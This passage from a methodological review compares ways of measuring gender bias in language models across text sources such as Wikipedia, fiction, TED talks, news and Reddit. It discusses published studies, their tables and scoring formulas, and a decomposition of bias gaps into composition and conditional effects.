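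Dividing by length matters little for short sentences like theirs, such as "I am emotional", but it would distort a comparison between domains. If a model makes the masculine version four times as probable as the feminine one, the rate is 0.52 for a sentence of 15 word pieces and 0.51 for one of 40. A domain with longer sentences therefore looks less biased even when the model's preference is the same.

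Masked models can also be used to score whole sentences. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness tests, includes a score called *pseudo-log-likelihood*. To compute it, the tester hides each word in turn, has the model predict it from all the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the hidden words. This lets the tester compare sentences that differ in several words, as they do after a gender swap.

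These methods work best on models trained only to continue text. Chen and colleagues left out the versions trained to follow instructions because those gave almost no probability to "he" or "she" as the next word after the test sentences.

### Averaging

The simplest overall result is the average log-odds score of all the sentences from a corpus. Another is the share of swapped pairs in which the masculine version is likelier:

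masculine share = number of pairs with p(masculine version) > p(feminine version) ÷ number of pairs

A share of 50% means no consistent preference. This measure is easy to understand and still common. *AmchiBias* (2026) uses the same kind of measure for stereotypes about communities in Goa. It also checks whether the model can distinguish sensible sentences from meaningless ones, since a model that can't interpret either version of a sentence will also score near 50%.

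The share ignores the size of each preference. In the two example sentences it is 50%, although the preference for "he" in the encyclopedia sentence is much stronger than the one for "she" in the novel sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) therefore reports both the share and the difference in log-probability. Belem and colleagues instead used a threshold to count pairs with similar probabilities as neutral, then subtracted the percentage of pairs that favoured men from the percentage that favoured women.

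An average can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. The corrected scores of the example sentences, 0.92 and −0.69, average 0.11, which makes the model look nearly unbiased. Separate averages for each context category, such as work and emotion, would show both preferences.

A few sources can also dominate the average. One long novel may contribute thousands of sentences about its heroine, so the "fiction" score mostly reflects those sentences. Webster and colleagues limited their final set to one passage per Wikipedia article for each pronoun form, and a test built from novels needs a similar limit per book.

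### Occupation sentences from Wikipedia

Alnegheimish and colleagues collected sentences about 893 professions from Wikipedia. They left out sentences about a field in general, such as stagecraft, and removed professions that are gendered by definition, like "actress". The resulting prompts produced much smaller gaps between "he" and "she" than their templates did.

A typical prompt, after editing by hand, is "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". The prompts averaged 16 words, compared with 4 for the templates. The Wikipedia prompts define occupations rather than describe people's lives, so a test built from Wikipedia biographies would cover different situations.

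The measure they used complicates the comparison with templates. They subtracted one pronoun's probability from the other's instead of taking a ratio, so the result depends on how likely the model is to produce either pronoun. After two of their own templates, "The [profession] whispered that" and "The [profession] wanted that", "he" was about twice as probable as "she" on average. But the average gap was 0.087 for the first and 0.006 for the second, where the model gave little probability to either pronoun.

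The word "where" at the end of a long definition may also be followed by many words besides pronouns. Some of the drop from templates to Wikipedia sentences could therefore come from the measure. Alnegheimish and colleagues report ratios for the templates but not for the Wikipedia prompts, so their results cannot show whether it does.

Replacing the occupation's name with "person" in the Wikipedia prompts did not have a consistent effect either. It cut the average gap from 0.051 to 0.024 in the smallest version of GPT-2 but raised it from 0.038 to 0.050 in the largest version compared. The rest of the definition still described the job, so the model could often infer the occupation.

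### BUG

Levy and colleagues built BUG, a collection of about 108,000 sentences, from Wikipedia and scientific writing, with no fiction. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns that usually connect a noun to a pronoun for the same person, such as "the officer who distinguished himself", and used a search engine that recognises grammar to find matching sentences. They kept only those whose noun was on a list of 183 professions from the US census. They labelled a sentence stereotypical if its pronoun matched the gender of most people in that profession.

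| Source corpus | Sentences | With masculine pronouns | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80,045 | 80% | 48,909 | 25,529 |
| PubMed abstracts | 24,307 | 66% | 4,099 | 3,665 |
| Covid-19 papers | 4,067 | 63% | 1,001 | 683 |

Relative to its size, Wikipedia supplied six times as many matches as PubMed. Even with grammatical patterns, the search sometimes connected the pronoun to the wrong noun. In "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right", "her" refers to Ann. In "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", "her" may refer to the ship. Levy and colleagues also found errors where the pronoun was in a quotation. These would probably be a bigger problem in novels, which have long stretches of dialogue.

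BUG gives a system the original sentence with its pronouns unchanged and checks whether the system translates the person's gender correctly or connects the pronoun to the right noun, depending on the task. All three translation systems did better on masculine sentences and on stereotypical ones in all eight target languages. SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that Levy and colleagues used to connect pronouns to nouns, was 10.2 points more accurate on masculine sentences than on feminine ones, and 6.0 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

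The results also varied by source. On PubMed, one translation system did slightly better with anti-stereotypical roles than with stereotypical ones. Levy and colleagues attribute this mostly to poor translation of scientific text, since the system's overall accuracy was low.

A gap in accuracy between masculine and feminine sentences is hard to interpret because the sentences themselves differ, and one group may be harder. Kocijan and colleagues found this problem in GAP, Webster and colleagues' set of Wikipedia passages. The feminine passages contained 6.30 names on average and the masculine ones 5.55, and the correct name was usually further from the pronoun in the feminine passages. A program that picked names at random, and so could not be biased, was only 85% as accurate on the feminine passages as on the masculine ones.

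### Counter-GAP

In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem by writing every passage in both genders. They used 1,575 works of fiction from BookCorpus and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. About half of the final passages come from historical fiction. They chose novels partly because swapping the gender of an invented character rarely contradicts a fact.

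They searched for passages of up to five sentences with exactly two male and two female names, and a pronoun that could refer to either person of its gender. This produced 2,585 passages. Each became a group of four:

- the original passage
- a version that exchanges the two men's names and the two women's names
- two versions that exchange the men's and women's roles, with the names arranged in both possible ways

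Three paid workers read each version and marked whom the pronoun referred to. Xie and colleagues discarded a group if the four answers differed, if a version contradicted common knowledge, or if the passage mentioned real people. After balancing the original genders, they had 1,002 groups, or 4,008 passages.

The score checks whether a model's answers change with gender. A model might also change its answer because it finds "Alice" easier than "Dora", so Xie and colleagues subtract the changes that occur when only the names differ:

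ΔI = I_across − I_within

Each group contains four masculine–feminine pairs of passages and two same-gender pairs. I_across is the share of masculine–feminine pairs in which the model gets one passage right and the other wrong. I_within is the same share for same-gender pairs.

In one group from the dataset, SpanBERT-large identified the right man in both masculine versions and failed in both feminine ones. All four cross-gender pairs were inconsistent and neither same-gender pair was, so ΔI is 1 − 0 = 1 and the group counts as gender bias. In another group, the model's only mistake was confusing Alice with Dora in one feminine version. Half of the cross-gender pairs and half of the same-gender pairs were inconsistent, so ΔI is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the group counts as confusion over names.

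Xie and colleagues trained four models to connect pronouns to names, then tested them this way. The table compares ΔI with the ordinary accuracy gap, in percentage points.

| Model | I_across | I_within | ΔI | Accuracy on masculine minus feminine passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 20.8 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| BERT-large | 12.6 | 10.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| SpanBERT-base | 13.6 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
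| SpanBERT-large | 7.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

All four values of ΔI are statistically significant. Names account for most of the inconsistency, so a test that skipped the subtraction would have greatly exaggerated the gender bias. The accuracy gap, by contrast, can understate the bias. For BERT-large it is only 0.5 points and not significant, because a group in which the model favours men can cancel one in which it favours women. However, ΔI does not show which gender the model favours, so a tester still needs the accuracy gap.

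The swapped passages do not appear to be harder than the originals. The models' accuracy on the two differed by at most 0.6 points, and none of the differences was significant. The human checks probably helped keep the difficulty similar, so researchers running a larger automatic test without them could not assume the same result.

### What a list of occupations leaves out

The main advantage of a corpus is that it contains situations the researcher did not think of, and selecting sentences by occupation gives up much of that advantage. If a sentence must contain a word from a list of 183 professions, a line about someone crying behind a kitchen door can enter the test only if the author calls that person by a listed profession, such as nurse or lawyer. The surrounding words still vary more than in a template, but the researcher has again limited the test to jobs in advance.

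Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, make this criticism of several well-known tests, including BUG. They built 837 sentences with ChatGPT's help, such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by", and measured how the largest GPT-2 model divided probability between "him" and "her" as the ending. The average share for "him" was 51%, and it fell to 40% when they replaced the occupation with "someone".

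The occupations had therefore offset a preference for "her" in the rest of the sentences, so the first result alone showed almost no bias. Some of that preference, though, may come from the structure all the sentences share rather than from words like "recipe".

An occupation list would exclude most sentences like those of Belem and colleagues, in which models preferred one gender even without strongly gendered words.

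A list of occupations would also make Wikipedia and fiction look more alike than they are. Applied to novels, it would keep sentences about doctors, captains and maids but drop most scenes of courtship, fear or private thought, which an encyclopedia lacks. A small difference between the two domains could then mean only that the list had removed the sentences in which they differ. A tester can avoid this by accepting any sentence with a suitable pronoun and then sorting the sentences by context. Counter-GAP comes closer to this than BUG does because it uses no occupation list, but it requires two men and two women, which excludes most scenes in which a character is alone.

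## Results when the model stays the same and the source text changes

No published study appears to have run the same data-centric bias test on both Wikipedia and fiction with the same model. The closest studies keep the model fixed but compare other texts, such as TED talks with news, template sentences with Reddit comments, or science fiction with other novels. Most of the models date from 2018 to 2022, so their scores don't describe current models.

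Changing the source text can affect the *amount* of bias, its *direction* (which gender the model favours) or its *kind* (which subjects or words produce it). A model might favour "he" equally strongly in two corpora, but mainly in sentences about jobs in one and about courage in the other. A tester who compared only the overall scores would miss this difference.

### From books to Wikipedia

In a supplement to their main experiments, Drechsel and Herbold used both Wikipedia text and fiction with the same models. They were studying how a model represents gender internally, so their results bear on bias only indirectly.

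They began with BookCorpus sentences in which a name determines the pronoun. They chose BookCorpus because novels usually call characters by their first names, whereas a model may already know whom a Wikipedia sentence is about. For each sentence they computed a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error on the correct pronoun. They did the same for the wrong pronoun. They then trained a small network to predict the difference between the two gradients from the first one alone, with all the information passing through a single number, *h*:

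h = tanh(w · g + b)

Here *g* is the gradient for the correct pronoun, *w* and *b* are values the small network learns, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The network can succeed only if *h* captures what distinguishes "she" from "he".

It did succeed on BookCorpus sentences held back from training. Feminine pronouns gave values near one end of the range, and masculine pronouns gave values near the other. The correlation between *h* and the correct gender was at least 0.91 in all seven models, which included BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2.

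Drechsel and Herbold then applied the same networks, without retraining, to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia texts were much longer than the BookCorpus sentences (about 400 words, compared with 17) and included headings and line breaks. They also had not gone through the filter that removed other clues to gender from the BookCorpus sentences. *h* still separated "she" from "he" well.

The results were weaker for gendered words other than "she" and "he". In the BERT models, *h* also separated pairs such as "woman" and "man", but more values fell near zero. In RoBERTa, it responded to little besides "she" and "he", and in the next-word models the separation was weaker for all other pairs. Changing the gendered word therefore weakened the result more than changing the domain did.

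If these models had represented gender differently in stories and encyclopedia articles, a network trained on stories would have failed on the articles. The result is therefore evidence against a strong domain effect, at least in how the models represent pronouns. But *h* shows which gender a hidden word has, not which gender the model would choose if the text left it open. A model could represent each pronoun the same way in both domains and still make "he" four times as probable as "she" in biographies but only twice as probable in novels.

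There are also two technical reasons for caution. Drechsel and Herbold present the Wikipedia results as plots, without correlations, so it is unclear how much accuracy the networks lost. Training was unstable for the smaller BERT model, and one of its three runs failed almost completely. The published results use the best run for each model.

### Talks and news in eight languages

In *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages*, Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues (2022) tested one masked model for each of eight languages, measuring each model's bias on both translated TED talks and translated articles from the news site Global Voices.

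They found the test sentences through the English versions. If an English sentence contained a masculine word or name and no feminine one, its translation went into the masculine set, and the reverse for the feminine set. They then cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one. For each sentence *T* of *n* words, they computed an average log-probability:

A(T) = (1/n) × [α₁ log p(w₁ | T) + … + αₙ log p(wₙ | T)]

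The weight α of a word reflects how much attention the model gives it when processing the sentence. Unlike the methods described earlier, this one hides no words, so the model has the whole sentence available when it assigns each probability.

The final score compares every masculine sentence *M* with every feminine sentence *F*:

score = 100 × [sum of C(M, F) over pairs where A(M) > A(F)] ÷ [sum of C(M, F) over all pairs]

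C(M, F) is the similarity the model computes between the two sentences, so more similar pairs count for more. Suppose there is one masculine sentence, "He is a baseball player", and two feminine ones, with similarities to it of 0.9 and 0.3. If the masculine sentence has the higher value only in the pair with a similarity of 0.9, the score is 100 × 0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 75. A score of 50 means no overall preference, and a higher score means the model favours masculine sentences.

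The table gives the scores and the approximate number of sentences behind them. "n.s." marks scores that did not differ significantly from random answers.

| Language | TED score | News score | Change | TED sentences | News sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.69 | 55.12 | +0.43 | 4,700 | 2,100 |
| Japanese | 54.52 | 50.99 (n.s.) | −3.53 | 6,200 | 1,800 |
| Arabic | 55.72 | 54.39 | −1.33 | 7,000 | 1,700 |
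| Spanish | 51.44 | 51.69 | +0.25 | 7,100 | 17,300 |
| Portuguese | 53.07 | 54.99 | +1.92 | 5,700 | 2,200 |
| Russian | 54.59 | 51.00 (n.s.) | −3.59 | 6,700 | 3,900 |
| Indonesian | 52.38 | 50.52 (n.s.) | −1.86 | 2,900 | 500 |
| Chinese | 52.86 | 51.80 | −1.06 | 6,800 | 3,400 |

The test finds significant bias in the Japanese, Russian and Indonesian models when it uses TED talks, but not when it uses news. The ranking of the models also changes: Russian has the third-highest score on TED talks and the sixth-highest on news, while Portuguese moves from fifth to second. All sixteen scores are above 50, so the direction of the measured bias stays the same.

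Kaneko and colleagues conclude from the Japanese and Russian results that measured bias depends on the corpus as well as the model. Their significance tests do not establish this, because each test compares a score with random answers and none compares the two corpora with each other. A score can lose significance simply because there are fewer sentences, which is a particular problem for Indonesian, with only about 500 news sentences. As a rough guide, the share of heads in 500 tosses of a fair coin has more than a one-in-three chance of being at least two percentage points away from 50%.

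The Russian result is harder to dismiss because the score fell by 3.59 points and the news set was larger than the Chinese one, which did produce a significant result. In Japanese, translation may have contributed to the fall. Japanese sentences often omit the subject, and a translation of "He owns a grocery store" in the news corpus had no word for "he". Kaneko and colleagues found that translations of news sentences kept the gender of "he" or "she" only about 60% of the time in Japanese, compared with over 80% in Russian. They did not check the TED talks, so it is unclear whether the loss of gender affected one domain more than the other.

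A more serious problem is that the masculine and feminine sentences are about different things. A model may give "He is a baseball player" a higher value than "She is a nurse" because of the words "baseball player", regardless of what it associates with men. If news articles describe men in more predictable language than TED talks do, the score will be higher for news articles even if the model responds to gender in the same way in both. Kaneko and colleagues tried to limit this by giving more weight to pairs of similar sentences. In a comparison on eleven English models, their score and a conventional paired test showed the same direction of bias 72% of the time.

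Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, object to the score for this reason and call it unstable and sensitive to the data. They also took sentences from TED talks, but compared each sentence only with its gender-swapped version. In one version of their method, the model, rather than a dictionary, supplies the most probable masculine and feminine words for that position in the sentence. They report that results on the same dataset often reversed when they used a different scoring method.

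The choice of score can therefore matter more than the differences in the table, none of which reverses the direction. The TED and news results show that two domains can lead to different conclusions about the same model, but not how much of the difference comes from the model's response to gender.

### Template sentences and text from real life

A larger change is to replace researchers' test sentences with sentences that people wrote for their own purposes. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) tested five models with both simple templates, such as "This is [word]", and Reddit comments.

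Their method extends the Word Embedding Association Test to models that represent a word differently in each sentence. They filled the templates with names, careers, family words and occupations, and collected Reddit comments containing the same words. They then measured how similar the model's internal representations of these words were. They ran the original test about careers and family, and a second test about occupations, with jobs such as "mechanic" and "lawyer" in one group and "nurse" and "librarian" in the other. As before, a positive effect size means the associations follow the stereotype.

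For the results below, they sampled up to 1,000 Reddit comments for each word.

| Model | Career and family, templates | Career and family, Reddit | Occupations, templates | Occupations, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| BERT | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| OPT | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.03 |

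The models compared are ELMo, from 2018, and the smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM, both from 2022. In OPT, the career effect was almost half as large on Reddit as on templates, while in ELMo both effects were larger on Reddit. The sign changed only in BLOOM, where all the values were close to zero.

From templates to Reddit, BERT's occupation effect shrank and its career effect grew. The occupation effect was more than twice as large as the career effect on templates, but the two were nearly equal on Reddit. A tester who used only templates would conclude that BERT's bias was mainly about occupations, which the Reddit results don't support. This is a modest change in the kind of bias, and there is no test of whether the difference is significant.

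Husse and Spitz also measured the same associations in two other ways. One uses a representation of the whole sentence instead of the single word, and the other combines many small tests on different samples of sentences. Five models, two stereotypes and three methods give 30 comparisons between templates and Reddit. The effect was closer to zero on Reddit in 23 of them, further from zero in six and equally far in one. These comparisons are not independent, since the three methods use the same models and words.

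The method can determine whether real text seems to increase or reduce bias. In ELMo, the career effect rose from 1.41 to 1.61 when Husse and Spitz used representations of single words, but fell from 1.38 to 0.87 when they used whole sentences. Anyone comparing Wikipedia with fiction would need to check that the result does not depend on a choice like this.

Across all of Husse and Spitz's tests, which also cover race and other subjects, templates tended to produce larger effects, but Reddit comments produced more statistically significant ones. Husse and Spitz suggest that real text makes subtler biases easier to detect. The larger number of sentences may also have helped. Husse and Spitz note that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American, so its comments are not a neutral sample of ordinary language.

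The experiment does not cover pronoun probabilities in Reddit comments. Husse and Spitz tried the probability-based method that Kurita and colleagues developed for BERT, but it produced no gender results on Reddit because some words were so rare that their probabilities were too small for the program to handle.

For next-word probabilities, the closest evidence is the comparison of templates and Wikipedia prompts by Alnegheimish and colleagues. The narrower gap on Wikipedia prompts, already described, appeared in every version of GPT-2, but the order of the versions changed:

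| Version of GPT-2 | Average gap on templates | Average gap on Wikipedia prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Small | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Medium | 0.142 | 0.042 |
| Large | 0.175 | 0.038 |

The large version had the widest gap on templates and the narrowest on Wikipedia prompts, so someone choosing the least biased version would pick a different one depending on the text. The differences between versions are small, though, and Alnegheimish and colleagues did not test them for significance. They also averaged the absolute size of the gaps, so the figures do not show whether the gap changed direction for any profession.

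Greater uncertainty about what came next in the longer Wikipedia prompts seems unlikely to explain much of the drop. The models gave the most probable next word an average probability of 0.24 to 0.31 on the Wikipedia prompts and 0.27 to 0.29 on the templates, although that word was not necessarily a pronoun.

The strongest signs of a change in direction come from another experiment by Kaneko and colleagues. They scored six models on translators' Japanese and Russian versions of the 262 gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs, the set of sentences by crowd workers, and on templates about occupations, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". In three of the six models, the two scores were on opposite sides of 50. One Japanese model scored 55.73 on the translated pairs and 45.40 on the templates, while a Russian model scored 48.85 on the pairs and 63.51 on the templates. Another Japanese model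 scored above 50 on both, but its score was 52.67 on the pairs and 88.31 on the templates.

These reversals are less clear than they look because the two scores measure slightly different things. On templates, a score above 50 means the model prefers masculine sentences. On CrowS-Pairs, it means the model prefers stereotypical sentences, some of which are about women, such as the claim that women cannot drive. A model could favour stereotypes about both genders without generally preferring masculine sentences.

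### Science fiction and other novels

A comparison within fiction gives some idea of how much the choice of books matters. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) tested the smaller version of RoBERTa on two collections. The first contains 336 works from Gollancz's SF Masterworks series, over 90% of them from 1910 to 2000. The second is a random sample of 700 English-language novels. Liu and colleagues describe it as covering the same period, although some of the novels they quote from it date from the 1860s.

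Liu and colleagues hid the words "man", "woman" and "person", or their plurals, one at a time and recorded RoBERTa's five most probable words for each gap. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted these predictions into groups, including masculine, feminine and neutral. For each of the three words, they drew five samples of 500 sentences from each collection. They removed sentences in which "man" meant humankind.

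This test measures how often RoBERTa's predictions match the gender of the author's word, which a gender swap does not. If RoBERTa predicts "man" where the author wrote "woman", something in the sentence has made a masculine word more probable.

| Hidden word | Gender of predictions | Science fiction | Other novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | masculine | 39.8% | 41.7% |
| man | feminine | 9.5% | 8.2% |
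| man | neutral | 30.1% | 27.7% |
| woman | feminine | 34.4% | 34.3% |
| woman | masculine | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| woman | neutral | 26.9% | 24.2% |
| person | neutral | 57.4% | 52.4% |
| person | masculine | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| person | feminine | 5.1% | 7.5% |

In both collections, RoBERTa predicted masculine words for "woman" about twice as often as feminine words for "man". The gap was 8.5 percentage points in the other novels (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.5) and 7.7 points in science fiction (6.7 to 8.6). The intervals overlap, so the gap may well be the same size in both. When RoBERTa predicted a gendered word for "person", the word was also masculine about twice as often as feminine in both collections.

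Science fiction produced more neutral predictions than Wikipedia, by 2.4 points for "man", 2.6 points for "woman" and 5.0 points for "person". All three differences were statistically significant. For "man" and "woman", the standardised effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.10, compared with 0.43 and 0.49 for the masculine lean in the two collections. By this measure, the masculine lean in both collections is at least four times as large as the difference between them.

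RoBERTa's confidence also varied with genre. Liu and colleagues measured it using *entropy*, which is low when one of the five predictions is far more probable than the others and high when all five are about equally probable. In the other novels, entropy was lowest for "man" (1.58) and higher for "person" (1.65) and "woman" (1.66). In science fiction, it was lowest for "person", at 1.59. The drop for "person" was statistically significant, but the changes for "man" and "woman" were not after correction for multiple tests.

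The two collections seem to differ more in which sentences lead to masculine predictions than in how often such predictions occur. In science fiction, RoBERTa tended to replace "person" with a masculine word in sentences about inventions, technology and physical action in groups. In the other novels, it did so more often in sentences about honour and professional standing. In "the ___ who had invented brain sockets", from Pat Cadigan's science fiction novel *Synners*, RoBERTa gave "man" a probability of 0.318 and included no feminine word in its top five predictions, although the inventor is a woman. In "A ___ of honor, and not a thief", from the other collection, it gave "man" a probability of 0.802.

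A tester would thus find a masculine lean in both collections, but might describe it as a bias about inventors in one and about honourable people in the other. Liu and colleagues support this difference with selected sentences rather than counts, so the observation is promising but still needs a proper test.

When the missing word was "man", feminine predictions often came from sentences about weakness or strong feelings. RoBERTa gave "woman" a probability of 0.695 in a line from an 1867 novel, "the strong ___, no longer able to bear up, wept like a very child", even though the character is a man and is described as strong. In Philip K. Dick's *Time Out of Joint*, a man's voice rises "in hysteria", and "woman" was again the most probable word. Both collections therefore contain scenes that can reveal an association between women and distress.

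Other examples show a weakness of the method. In Ursula Le Guin's *The Word for World Is Forest*, women run the cities and towns, but RoBERTa predicted "men" with a probability of 0.747. Liu and colleagues link this to the historical association between men and public authority. But the same sentence mentions a "Men's Lodge", and the visible word "Men's" may have made "men" more probable.

The study found an association that a test limited to "he" and "she" would miss. RoBERTa's predictions for "woman" included words for sexual orientation at 13 of 2,418 places in science fiction and 8 of 2,554 in the other novels. For "man", this happened three times in science fiction and never in the other novels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small to compare the genres.

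Some of the difference between the science fiction and the other novels may come from how the books were chosen rather than from genre. A publisher selected the science fiction for a series of classics that includes well-known feminist works, while the other novels are a random sample. Both collections are also fiction, so comparing them cannot show how far either would differ from Wikipedia.

### Amount, direction and kind

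The table shows what changed in each comparison. "Not measured" means that the experiment could not detect a change of that type.

| Texts compared | Did the amount change? | Did the direction change? | Did the kind change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus and Wikipedia (Drechsel and Herbold) | Not measured; the models represented "he" and "she" similarly in both | Not measured | Not measured |
| TED talks and news (Kaneko and colleagues) | Yes, by up to 3.6 points, but with no test between the two corpora | No | Not measured |
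| Templates and Reddit comments (Husse and Spitz) | Yes; usually smaller on Reddit | Only where effects were small | Slightly, in BERT |
| Templates and Wikipedia prompts (Alnegheimish and colleagues) | Yes; 63% to 78% smaller on Wikipedia prompts | Not measured | Not measured |
| Templates and translated CrowS-Pairs (Kaneko and colleagues) | Yes, by 10 to 36 points | In three of six models, but the scores count different things | Not measured |
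| Science fiction and other novels (Liu and colleagues) | Slightly | No | Possibly, judging from selected sentences |

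## Why the same model gives different answers in different text

A model can get different bias scores on Wikipedia and on fiction for four reasons. One corpus may lack a subject that the other covers. Both may cover the same subjects, but in different proportions. The model may respond differently to the same subject in another style or setting. Or the gap may be noise, in which case it would shrink or change direction with other sentences, another wording or another training run. A single score for each corpus is not enough to tell which reason applies.

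### Subjects missing from a corpus

A corpus score cannot reflect associations with subjects that the corpus lacks. Tests built around occupations are the best-studied example. Sabir and Sharma, who found that GPT-2's preference changed when "someone" replaced the occupation, also tried to measure what the other words contribute. Each of their sentences names an occupation, an object and an action, such as a chef, a recipe and crafting. They adjusted the model's probability for each pronoun *g* according to its similarity to one of these words, *c*:

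adjusted score = p(g | sentence)^(1 − sim(g, c))

Here sim(g, c) is the similarity between the embeddings of the words g and c. A probability is less than 1, so raising it to a smaller exponent gives a larger number. If "recipe" is close to "her", the score of "her" goes up.

Sabir and Sharma repeated this with five sets of embeddings. When they adjusted for the object, the share for "him" was 36% to 47%, so all five sets leaned towards "her". When they adjusted for the action, the share was 46% to 55%, and three of the five sets leaned towards "him". They conclude that objects lean feminine and actions masculine, but only the result for objects held in all five sets. The adjustment also comes from the embeddings, so it partly reflects associations that may not be present in GPT-2.

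Removing the occupation is a more direct test, but the result depends on the word that replaces it, and no replacement is obviously neutral. In GPT-J, a larger next-word model, the share for "him" was 53% with the occupations, 41% with "someone" in their place and 65% with "person".

### Dividing a gap into two parts

If both corpora cover the same context categories, a tester can separate the mix of subjects from the model's response to them. Let *w* be a category's share of the sentences in a corpus, and *b* the average log-odds score of those sentences. The corpus score is:

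B = sum of w × b over all categories

The gap between Wikipedia (W) and fiction (F) has two parts:

composition effect = sum of (w_W − w_F) × (b_W + b_F) ÷ 2

conditional effect = sum of (w_W + w_F) ÷ 2 × (b_W − b_F)

The difference B_W − B_F is the sum of two effects. The *composition effect* arises because the corpora contain the categories in different proportions. The *conditional effect* is the difference that remains when the proportions are equal, because the model responds differently to the same category in the other corpus.

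Here is an invented example with two categories. As before, a positive score means that the model prefers "he".

| Category | Share of Wikipedia | Score in Wikipedia | Share of fiction | Score in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 70% | +0.8 | 20% | +0.5 |
| Emotion | 30% | −0.1 | 80% | −0.6 |
| Whole corpus | 100% | +0.53 | 100% | −0.38 |

The Wikipedia score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.53, and the fiction score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.38. The gap is 0.91, and it divides as follows:

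| Category | Composition effect | Conditional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325 | 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 |
| Emotion | −0.5 × −0.35 = 0.175 | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Slightly more than half of the gap comes from the mix of subjects. The rest comes from the model, which leans less towards "he" in fiction in both categories.

The model makes "he" 2.2 times as probable as "she" in Wikipedia's sentences about work, and "she" 1.8 times as probable as "he" in fiction's sentences about emotion. Yet the plain average of the two corpus scores is 0.075, which looks like almost no bias.

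This arithmetic is a version of the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to explain gaps in pay. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates it to gaps in a model's performance between two datasets. In machine learning, the two parts are usually called covariate shift and outcome shift, as in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which also looks for the subgroups where each shift does the most harm. Looking at subgroups is useful here too, because conditional effects in opposite directions can cancel. If fiction raised the work score and lowered the emotion score, these effects could add up to zero even though the model responded differently to both subjects.

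### What the division depends on

The formulas use the average of the two corpora's shares, but a tester could use the shares of one corpus instead. In the example, the conditional effect is 0.36 with Wikipedia's shares and 0.46 with fiction's. Neither choice is more correct, so a result that depends heavily on it is weak.

The comparison is harder when one corpus lacks a category. Suppose a fifth of the Wikipedia sentences are about sport, with an average score of +1.5, and the rest keep the same mix of work and emotion. If the novels have no sport, the Wikipedia score rises to 0.72 and the gap to 1.10. The shared categories still account for 0.91 of that 1.10, and sport for the other 0.19. But fiction has no score for sport, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to sport in a novel. Entering a zero would assume that the model has no preference there.

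Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, worked out a method for this situation. One of their examples is a model that learned to predict employment from West Virginia data. It was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. They compare the model's performance only on the kinds of people who are common in both states, and count the rest of the drop as a difference in population. Applied to context categories, their method gives each category this weight, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1:

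shared weight = w_W × w_F ÷ (w_W + w_F)

A category's weight is large if both corpora have many sentences in it, and zero if either has none. In the two-category example, work gets 42% of the weight and emotion gets 58%. With these weights, the conditional effect is 0.42, almost the same as before.

The division also depends on how finely the tester sorts the sentences. Suppose "work" contains both senior posts, where the model's score is +1.0 in both corpora, and ordinary jobs, where it is 0 in both. If 80% of Wikipedia's work sentences and 50% of fiction's are about senior posts, the averages are +0.8 and +0.5, as in the table. The difference comes entirely from the mix of jobs within the category, so splitting "work" in two would move 0.135 from the conditional effect to the composition effect. A conditional effect is the difference that the chosen categories leave unexplained, which is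 not necessarily an effect of style.

### One model, several datasets

The gender a model favours can reverse from one set of sentences to another, even without strongly gendered words. Belem and colleagues tested 28 models on five sets of sentences, all filtered for gendered words. They found that the models were rarely neutral, and also recorded which gender each one favoured. ChatGPT wrote three of the sets around the same 500 words, with at most 5, 10 or 20 words per sentence. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, are handwritten sets about occupations.

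The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model clearly favoured the feminine version, minus the percentage in which it clearly favoured the masculine one. A negative number here means a lean towards men, unlike in the log-odds scores.

| Model | ChatGPT, up to 5 words | ChatGPT, up to 10 words | ChatGPT, up to 20 words | WinoBias | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | +21 | +18 | +30 | −55 | −46 |
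| OLMo 7B | +48 | +39 | +47 | −72 | −67 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27 | −6 | +7 | −65 | −42 |
| OPT 6.7B | −51 | −22 | −3 | −62 | −46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −52 | −26 | −3 | −63 | −54 |

Pythia shows a moderate lean towards women on ChatGPT's sentences and a strong lean towards men on WinoBias. This difference is far larger than those between TED talks and news, or between science fiction and other novels. But WinoBias's handwritten sentences differ from ChatGPT's in both subject and construction, so the comparison cannot separate a composition effect from a conditional one.

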